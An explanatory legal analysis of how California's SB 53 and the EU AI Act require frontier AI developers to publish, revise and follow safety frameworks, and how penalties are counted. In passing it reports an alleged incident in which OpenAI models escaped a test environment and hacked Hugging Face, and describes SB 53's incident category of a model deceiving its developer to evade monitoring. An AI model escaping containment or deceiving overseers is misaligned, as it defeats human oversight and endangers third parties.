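# How California and the EU enforce the duty of AI developers to publish and revise their safety frameworks

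## What the two laws require, and who enforces them

California and the European Union each have a law that requires the largest AI developers to write and follow safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. The Californian law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. The European law is the AI Act, a much broader regulation in which only a few articles concern the companies that make general-purpose models,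 the kind used in chatbots and coding agents.

In California, the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces the framework duties by suing in court, and only he can seek SB 53's penalties for violating them. In the EU, the European Commission is the enforcer, and its AI Office supervises model developers with powers that range from requesting documents to imposing fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

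### What a framework is for, and why a company might fall short of it

Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer picks some dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. It commits in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, or to hold the model back until those safeguards exist.

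Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, reviewed several, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Google DeepMind's was already in its third version. The California Legislature called the practice an industry norm in its findings at the start of SB 53, but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient (reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

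A company might publish its framework late, weaken it or ignore it because testing takes time and rivals are releasing models too. A threshold that looked remote when the company wrote it can later block the release of a finished model, and by then rewriting the threshold is easier than complying with it. The legal duty to follow the framework also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since precise ones carry more legal risk.

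Evidence about actual motives is scarce. The bluntest claim comes from Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed an internal culture that puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety. This is a plaintiff's accusation, and it concerns how OpenAI tested its models more than what it wrote in its framework.

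Many revisions are legitimate. Tests go out of date within months, and an unchanged framework would soon describe obsolete models. California and the EU therefore both expect developers to revise their frameworks, which makes it hard for the enforcer to tell whether a revision keeps a framework current or weakens it.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

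A "large frontier developer" must write a framework for managing these risks, implement it, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, under the text in AGORA. The duty to comply is what turns a company's own promises into something the Attorney General can enforce. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters. They include:

- the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards that follow when a model reaches them
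- the review that takes place before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- the risks of internal use, including the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight
- the criteria that trigger an update of the framework itself.

The statute does not specify how strict the answers must be. It requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, but does not require any particular level. As far as the text goes, a developer could choose a very high threshold, describe it accurately and satisfy this part of the law.

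SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", set a standard for the justification, or forbid a developer to weaken its framework. Because of the 30-day window, a developer can work under the new text for up to a month before anyone outside the company can read it.

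A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only basic information, such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model. A system card (the technical report that many companies already release with a model) meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

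In AGORA's text, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that keeps a model in-house therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it. The company must still send a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that also receives incident reports. These summaries are due every three months by default.

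SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and followed their framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

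Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A large frontier developer that breaks these duties risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

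### What the EU requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", where a "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk. The definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale, and sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. According to Help Net Security, the Commission's examples include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

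Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article's wording. Under Article 55, providers must therefore reduce the risk itself, while SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own description of what it does. Article 55 does not require a safety framework, which comes instead from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help providers show compliance with the Act.

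The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. Some of the required contents resemble California's list: risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, who inside the company is responsible, and how the company will update the document. The Code goes further than California in that signatories must also justify their criteria for calling a risk acceptable and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

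The EU's deadlines are tighter than California's. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to the FAQ on the European Commission's AI Act help desk. The signatory must then confirm its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. A company therefore has at most about six weeks after passing the threshold to confirm its framework. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. SB 53 sets no such deadline for a first framework. On a plain reading, a company must have one as soon as it meets the definition of a large frontier developer.

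For revisions, Samwald and colleagues set out a routine:

- Every update carries a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed. This applies to small changes as well, so a signatory cannot skip the explanation by calling a change immaterial.
- The AI Office gets access to the updated text, again unredacted, within five business days of its confirmation.
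- The company assesses its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it placed the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident or a near miss can be such a ground, even one that involves another company's similar model.
- The assessment has to cover any instances in which the company did not follow its framework, with the reasons, and a plan to fix whatever could lead to more of them.

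Signatories must also keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could argue that a weaker framework breaks the commitment even if the changelog is perfect. Bonta can't make that argument. Its strength depends on what counts as the state of the art, which people will disagree about in a field this young.

Signatories also write a Model Report for each model, which contains the risk assessment and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model reaches the market. The Office can let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim version without delay. Signatories update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

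### Publication in California, submission in Europe

The two regimes differ most in who can read these documents. SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework. Under the Code, the company sends the full text to the regulator and publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", in the words of Samwald and colleagues. The company initially decides whether a summary is necessary. It may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would undermine its safeguards, and it need not publish a summary of the framework if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code.

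Each arrangement has a drawback for enforcement. Bonta's office can draw on complaints from anyone who compares two versions of a framework, such as a researcher or a journalist, but the company may have redacted the versions they read. The AI Office reads the whole document, but it may be the only outside reader.

The gap is smaller for a company under both laws, because people in the EU can also read the framework it publishes for California. However, neither law requires the company to use the same document for both purposes, so it could publish a less detailed version and give the AI Office a fuller one. The gap is widest for developers covered only by the EU rules.

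### Which companies the laws cover

SB 53 sets two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, with the full framework duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing start-up could train a frontier model and go months without having to publish a framework.

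The EU has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The European Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it can designate smaller models with comparable capabilities or impact. A provider can contest this classification with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the Commission says the duties apply until it accepts the provider's argument. A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider. The rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

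The Act can cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least where that use is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU, or where it affects the rights of people there.

A practical weakness of compute thresholds is that outsiders can rarely check how much computing a training run took. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

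### Who signed the Code

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. It is still not a safe harbour, because under its own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its duties under the Act. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

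In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. That chapter contains the framework commitments, so xAI has made the same ones as OpenAI and Google, but it must find other ways to show compliance on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

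A company that stays out of the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must demonstrate compliance through other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission then judges whether those means are adequate. In a case against OpenAI, the AI Office can start from commitments with deadlines, such as the five business days, whereas in a case against Meta it would first have to work out what Article 55 requires in that particular case.

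### When the duties and powers began

- **2 August 2025.** The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission could not yet enforce them: requests for information, access to models and recalls had to wait a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so that providers could work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.
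- **1 January 2026.** SB 53 took effect. Its text has no comparable grace period, so the duties and the Attorney General's power to sue over them arrived on the same day.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained the power to investigate model providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported. A package of amendments that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the powers over general-purpose models arrived on schedule.

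Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's guidance as it stood in April 2026, everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) counts as a single model, whatever name the provider sells it under. A 2026 release with a new name and new abilities may therefore still count as a model from before August 2025. The Commission acknowledged that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the developer has not made public.

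## Which framework failures California can penalize, and how penalties are counted

SB 53's penalty clause, section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, is only two sentences long. The first lists four failures for which a large frontier developer can owe the state a civil penalty. In the text on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, they are:

- failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that SB 53 requires
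- making a statement that breaks the ban on false or misleading claims
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The second sentence reserves the suit for the Attorney General.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although SB 53 also puts some duties on smaller ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that lies about the dangers of its frontier model therefore breaks SB 53 but owes no penalty under it.

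The list also leaves out some duties of large developers. Skipping the annual review of a framework isn't obviously a failure to publish anything, and neither is destroying the unredacted text that a developer must keep for five years. Bonta could still seek a penalty for the skipped review if the framework promised an annual review, because the company would have failed to comply with its own framework.

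### Failing to publish a compliant document

SB 53 requires four kinds of document from a large developer: the framework, the new text and justification after a material modification, a transparency report for each new model, and regular summaries of internal-use risk sent to OES. A violation is easier to identify when a document is missing than when it exists but says very little, because the law does not define "compliant".

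The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, reproduces an early draft that required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail". From 2030, the draft would also have required them to hire independent auditors, who would have reported any passage too unclear to show whether the company had complied. The final text omits both requirements, and the developer has to describe only how it "approaches" each of the ten matters. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of the audits and simpler disclosure requirements among the changes to the bill.

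Suppose a framework's only sentence on outside assessors is "We consult third parties where appropriate." The company could plausibly claim that this describes its approach. Bonta could reply that it gives readers no information, and cite a provision in AGORA's copy of the act that requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. He would have a strong case if a framework omitted one of the ten matters altogether, but probably a weak one if it were only vague.

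Redactions raise a similar problem. The law allows only "necessary" redactions, so a framework with too much blacked out would violate it, but Bonta would have to see the hidden text to prove that.

### When a change is "material"

SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) noted. The term surely includes doubling a danger threshold and excludes correcting a typo. It is harder to say whether it includes replacing "will" with "intends to", swapping one test for another, or moving the details of a safeguard from the public framework into an internal manual.

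A change could sensibly count as material if it affects what the company has to do before it trains, uses or releases a model. Switching to "intends to" would then be material, even though it alters only a word or two, because it turns a promise into an aim. Moving a safeguard into an internal manual would be material if the company could then change the safeguard without telling anyone. But a court could choose a different test, such as whether an informed reader would care about the change.

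The developer first decides whether a change to its framework is material, and SB 53 doesn't require it to explain how it decides. The law does require the framework to describe how the developer determines that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

The start of the 30-day publication period is also uncertain. The period runs from when the developer "makes" the modification, which could mean the day the board approves the new text or the day staff begin to work under it. A company that used a looser threshold for two months before approving it would argue that the period began on the day of approval.

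### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it could also cover a blog post, an interview or testimony to legislators. But it applies only to *materially* false or misleading statements, and the law doesn't define that term either.

Under the exception, in subdivision (e) of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, good faith alone is not enough, because the statement must also have been reasonable. Three examples show how this might work:

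- A spokesperson says that the company completed every test its framework requires, relying on a careful internal report that later turns out to contain an error. The exception probably applies.
- A chief executive sincerely believes the same thing but never asked anyone. She acted in good faith, but a court could well find the statement unreasonable.
- The safety team knows that it skipped a test, and the press office, which doesn't know, announces full compliance. The answer depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's, and SB 53 has no rule for this.

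The law also doesn't specify whether the company has to prove the exception or Bonta has to disprove it. The burden of proof could decide a close case, since the company would hold most of the evidence about what its people knew.

The exception covers only statements. A company that breaks its framework by an honest mistake cannot use good faith as a defence to the charge of non-compliance, although good faith might reduce the penalty. The July draft had no such exception, and the September analysis lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' objections to the bill.

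A company can't avoid the ban by saying nothing, because its transparency report for each new model has to cover the steps it took to fulfil its framework. A developer that skipped a promised test can admit this in the report, but either omitting or misdescribing it could be a further violation.

### Failing to report an incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

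The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of incident, three of which require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. The July draft also covered a loss of control that damaged only property and the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Under the final text, a developer whose model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may have nothing to report, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes.

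Missing the deadline to report a critical safety incident can also be a framework failure. Every framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to these incidents. If that description includes a promise to notify OES, a company that doesn't do so has failed both to report the incident and to follow its framework.

SB 53 lets OES designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. As Morrison Foerster (2025) explained, a developer that declares its intent to follow the federal rule then counts as complying with California's. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

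### Failing to follow the framework

The duty to comply with the framework was a late addition. The July version required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the enacted text adds "comply with". Under the July version, auditors would have checked whether a company had "substantially complied". The enacted text has no such qualifier, so on its face a small departure, such as hiring one outside evaluator after promising two, is a violation, though the penalty could be tiny.

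Whether a company has departed from its framework depends almost entirely on how it wrote the framework. A commitment such as "We will not release a model above this threshold without safeguard X" is easy to breach, and the breach is fairly easy to prove, while "We will consider additional safeguards" is very hard to breach. If the framework lets the chief executive waive a safeguard, a company that releases a model after a waiver still complies. OpenAI and its critics have already disagreed over whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, satisfied a commitment in its framework.

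### Why a weaker framework can be lawful

SB 53 does not set how strict a framework must be. A developer can therefore raise a threshold or drop a safeguard without violating the law if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, still covers the ten required matters, and tells the truth.

A justification can be weak and still comply with the law, as long as it is the company's real reason. For example, a company could write, "Our competitors have released similar models without this safeguard, and we no longer think it is worth the delay." A false justification, however, would probably be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Bonta can therefore challenge the honesty of a justification far more easily than its quality.

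A justification presumably has to meet some minimum. If a company wrote only "We have updated our framework to reflect our current approach," a court might refuse to call that a justification, because the only reason it gives for the change is that the company wanted to make it. But the law gives no guidance on how much more a company would have to write.

Revising a framework doesn't excuse an earlier breach. If a company releases a model in March in violation of its framework, it can't cure the violation by rewriting the framework in April. A framework can also restrict its own revision, for instance by requiring approval from a safety committee. A company that revised the framework without that approval would violate it.

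### At most $1 million, with no higher tier for repeat violations

The penalty for each violation depends on "the severity of the violation", up to $1 million, with no minimum. Only large frontier developers can owe a penalty, and by definition they have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue.

Some summaries of SB 53 mention a $10 million penalty for repeat violations. The figure comes from the July draft, which graded penalties by what the company knew and how dangerous the violation was:

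- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous in this sense, but not both
- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both, and up to $10 million for each later one.

The committee's second analysis shows that the legislature had cut the maximum to $1 million by September. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described the penalty to his colleagues as $1 million per violation, according to a transcript on CalMatters. The codified section has no repeat-offender tier. Its wording in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) is the same as in Public.Law's earlier copy.

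The final law kept higher penalties for worse violations but dropped the instructions for measuring severity. A judge could reasonably consider the two factors in the old draft, knowledge and danger. She could also consider how long the violation lasted, whether the company gained from it, or whether the company had committed the same violation before. A repeat violation might therefore lead to a higher penalty, but never above $1 million.

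### One violation or many

SB 53 caps the penalty per violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company publishes its revised framework 15 days late, it may have committed one violation or 15, one for each day.

Other California laws specify how penalties are counted. The state's AI Transparency Act, which sits just before SB 53 in the same code, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and makes each day a "discrete violation", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. A law on age signals from operating systems and app stores counts penalties per affected child, as Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.503* shows. A developer would cite these laws to argue that the legislature left daily counting out of SB 53 on purpose.

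The July draft gives the developer a second argument against daily penalties. It used late publication as its example of a minor violation and let a first offender avoid a penalty by fixing it within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. The same legislature is unlikely to have then meant to allow $1 million for every day of delay. The AI Transparency Act's daily penalty is also only 1/200 of that amount.

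Bonta's best reply is that the duty to publish continues until the company meets it, so the company breaks the law again each day. He could add that a single capped penalty gives a company little reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally helps him somewhat. I still expect most courts to treat one late document as one violation and to consider the length of the delay when they assess its severity.

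The opposite question is whether one mistake can count as several violations. If a developer skips a promised test and then publishes a transparency report claiming it ran the test, it has failed to follow its framework and made a false statement. The report may also be noncompliant. The penalty clause joins its triggers with "or", so it is unclear whether Bonta can collect under more than one of them for the same events. The case for separate penalties is stronger when the company acted twice, by skipping the test and then lying about it, than when one false statement falls under two triggers.

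### An invented case

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to hold back any model that scores above 20 percent on a test of weapons-related tasks until it has added stronger safeguards. On 1 March, the developer adopts a revised framework that raises the threshold to 40 percent. This is clearly a material modification, so the developer has until 31 March to publish the revised framework and a justification. On 10 April, a spokesperson tells a reporter that the developer follows its safety framework. The developer publishes the revised framework on 15 April, 45 days after the change, without a justification.

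**On a narrow reading, the company committed one violation.** It had a single duty, to publish the new text with a justification by 31 March, and it failed once. The spokesperson's statement was true, because the company was following the framework it had adopted. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

On a broad reading, the company committed three violations. It published the text late, never published a justification, and misled the public. On 10 April readers could see only the 20 percent threshold, so they would have understood the spokesperson to mean that the company was still applying it. The company might invoke the good-faith exception, but the statement is harder to call reasonable because the publication deadline had passed ten days earlier. The maximum penalty on this reading is $3 million.

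The total is far larger if each day of delay counts as a separate violation. The text was 15 days late, and the justification will be 30 days late if it is still missing on 30 April. Adding one violation for the statement brings the total to 46.

| Possible violation | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Broad reading, counted by the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text published 15 days late | 1, including the missing justification | 1 | 15 |
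| No justification by 30 April | counted above | 1 | 30 |
| Statement of 10 April | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** | **46** |
| **Maximum penalty** | **$1 million** | **$3 million** | **$46 million** |

These amounts are maximums, and a court could set the actual penalty far lower if nobody came to harm and the company released no model in the meantime. Under the July draft, the late notice would have cost at most $10,000 if the company had missed the deadline unknowingly, and nothing if this was its first violation and it had published the missing justification within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General.

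Suppose that on 20 March the company also released a model that had scored 30 percent, without applying the stronger safeguards. The release broke the published framework but complied with the one the company had adopted. On the broad reading, this is a fourth violation, which raises the maximum penalty to $4 million if violations are not counted daily.

The text of SB 53 favors the company. It defines a framework as "documented" protocols, without saying that they must be public, and its 30-day rule implies that a modification can exist before anyone outside has seen it. Bonta has the better argument from the law's purpose, because the company's reading would let a developer rewrite an inconvenient threshold on the morning of a release and tell the public a month later. The transparency report that the company had to publish by 20 March might help him more. It had to summarize the company's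 risk assessment, and it could be misleading in itself if it implied that the old threshold still applied.

If the company had instead released no model before 31 March, and on that date had published the 40 percent threshold with an honest reason for it, Bonta would have had nothing to penalize, even though the framework would have been just as weak.

### Subpoenas and the Unfair Competition Law

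SB 53 does not itself give the Attorney General power to demand documents, so he has to rely on his general powers. The main one is the investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that he can make before filing a lawsuit. He served one on OpenAI around the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let him request unredacted copies of a developer's records.

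A subpoena could fill several of the gaps in the evidence described above by producing the date when staff began to work under a new threshold, the emails that show what a spokesperson knew, and the full text behind a redaction. The duty to keep unredacted text for five years is useful mainly because the text can then be subpoenaed.

Bonta can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute that IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarizes as covering unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the UCL covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over a breach of another statute, which could in principle be SB 53.

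The UCL would help the Attorney General in three ways. First, he could sue over violations that SB 53's penalty clause omits, such as a small frontier developer's missing transparency report or a large developer's skipped annual review. Second, he could ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, so without the UCL or another general law he could seek a penalty for a missing justification but might have no way to make the company publish one. Third, he could argue that a practice was unfair or fraudulent even if it did not violate SB 53.

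The drawback of the UCL is its smaller penalty. Bonta's suit against OpenAI asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one company would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. The UCL total also depends on how a court counts violations. It could reach 400 if the court counts each person who received a misleading statement, but may not if it counts the statement once.

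Bonta brought that suit under general state laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the state's public-nuisance law, but not SB 53's penalty section.

He might be able to use both laws for the same conduct. SB 53's duties are cumulative with those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. A developer could object that the legislature set a specific penalty for framework failures and didn't intend a second one through a general statute. That objection would be hard to win given the wording about cumulative duties, but a court would have to decide it.

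The effect of the good-faith exception is harder to predict. A statement that falls under it doesn't violate SB 53, so Bonta couldn't borrow SB 53 to challenge it. He could still call it fraudulent under the UCL, where the usual test is whether the public was likely to be deceived and the speaker's sincerity matters much less. The company would argue that the legislature deliberately protected such statements, and Bonta would reply that SB 53 doesn't prohibit them but doesn't permit them either.

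### Whether private plaintiffs could use the same route

A customer or competitor can't sue for SB 53's penalty. But private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and California courts have sometimes let them base UCL claims on violations of statutes that gave them no right to sue directly. Whether they could base a claim on a violation of SB 53 is untested.

The text supports both sides. The word "only" in the penalty clause applies to the action for a civil penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff would not be seeking. The provision on existing remedies also favours the plaintiff. A developer would reply that the legislature gave enforcement to one official so that companies would not face many private suits over their frameworks, and that the UCL shouldn't undo this choice.

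Even if a court accepted the theory, few people could sue. Since 2004, the UCL has allowed private suits only by plaintiffs who lost money or property as a result of the practice. A subscriber would need to show that she paid for a chatbot because the company said it followed its safety framework, and very few customers choose a chatbot for that reason. A large business customer whose contract mentioned the framework would have a better chance. A researcher who noticed that a justification was missing could not sue, because she would not have lost money or property.

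The remedies are also modest. A private plaintiff can recover money the developer took from her and seek an injunction, but the UCL doesn't provide damages. If a runaway model wrecked another company's servers, that company would need a different legal claim to recover the cost of repairs. The injunction is probably more valuable in a framework case, since one successful plaintiff could in theory get a court to order the developer to publish a missing document.

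District attorneys and some city attorneys can also seek UCL penalties. If they too can base UCL claims on violations of SB 53, the Attorney General would lose some control over how the state enforces that law, although he alone could still seek its $1 million penalty.

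## How the AI Office moves from a question to a fine

In the EU, a case against a model provider usually starts with an informal conversation. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Commission can demand documents, test the model, require changes, take the model off the market, open formal proceedings and impose a fine. It can skip most of these steps. According to the Future of Life Institute, the power to fine doesn't depend on the other powers, so the Commission could fine a company for ignoring a request for documents without testing its model.

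Suppose the developer from the invented Californian case has also signed the Code of Practice. In March 2027, it raises its threshold on a test of weapons-related tasks from 20 to 40 percent. It then releases a model that scored 30 percent, without adding the stronger safeguards that the old threshold required. It also misses the five-day deadline for giving the AI Office access to the revised framework.

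### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office would probably begin with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange about how the company assesses and mitigates risk. It regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It held them in the year before it gained its formal powers and planned to continue or even intensify them afterwards. It may use the formal powers where a dialogue is not enough.

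In the example, the AI Office would ask where the revised framework is and why the threshold changed. The company might send the document the same day with an apology, and many cases of late paperwork will presumably end this way. But a dialogue has no legal deadline, so a company that keeps promising an answer can delay for some time before the AI Office stops waiting.

The AI Act also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. This step is more formal because inviting a company to the dialogue restarts the time limit for imposing a fine, and the Commission can make some of the commitments the company offers there legally binding.

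A company that lies in an informal dialogue may already risk a fine. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request "or" supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could argue that the words after "or" cover any information a provider gives it. The company would reply that they cover only answers to formal requests, because the Commission's duty to warn providers about these fines is in Article 91. The company's reading seems more natural, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

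### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request any documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a violation first, so it could send the same questions to every provider as a routine check or ask a single company about one missing document. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026.

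A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. A company can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Lawyers may answer for the company, but it remains fully responsible for what they send.

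For the example, a useful request would ask for:

- both versions of the framework, with the date on which the company confirmed each
- the model's test results and the dates of the tests
- the records of the decision to raise the threshold, including any objections from staff
- the analysis behind the decision to release the model without the stronger safeguards.

These documents would show whether the company changed the threshold because it had learned that the test was too sensitive, or because its new model had failed the test.

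### Why a model provider can't ignore a "simple request"

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026, introduced Article 75a. This article lets the AI Office ask for information either by simple request or by decision. The recipient of a simple request does not have to reply, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. The exemption emerged in negotiations among the member states, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

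Article 75a applies only to AI *systems* (the products that companies build with models) that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The amendments did not change Article 91. Every request under that article is mandatory, and the provider of a model "shall supply the information requested".

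One company can receive both types of request. OpenAI, for example, makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that runs on them. It could lawfully ignore a simple request about ChatGPT, but it would have to answer an Article 91 request about a GPT model. A safety framework concerns the risks of models, so questions about it fall under Article 91.

### Not answering and answering falsely

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring an Article 91 request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts it at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 3 percent or €15 million, both for ignoring a request and for answering it inaccurately. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to comply with a request may itself lead to a fine, but doesn't give a separate amount.

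The European Commission's *Article 101* supports the higher figure, because it lists failure to comply with a request and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in the same point, under the same maximum fine. Christoph's lower figure matches the one the Mondaq article gives for false information about AI systems under Article 99, so he may have applied the rule for systems to models.

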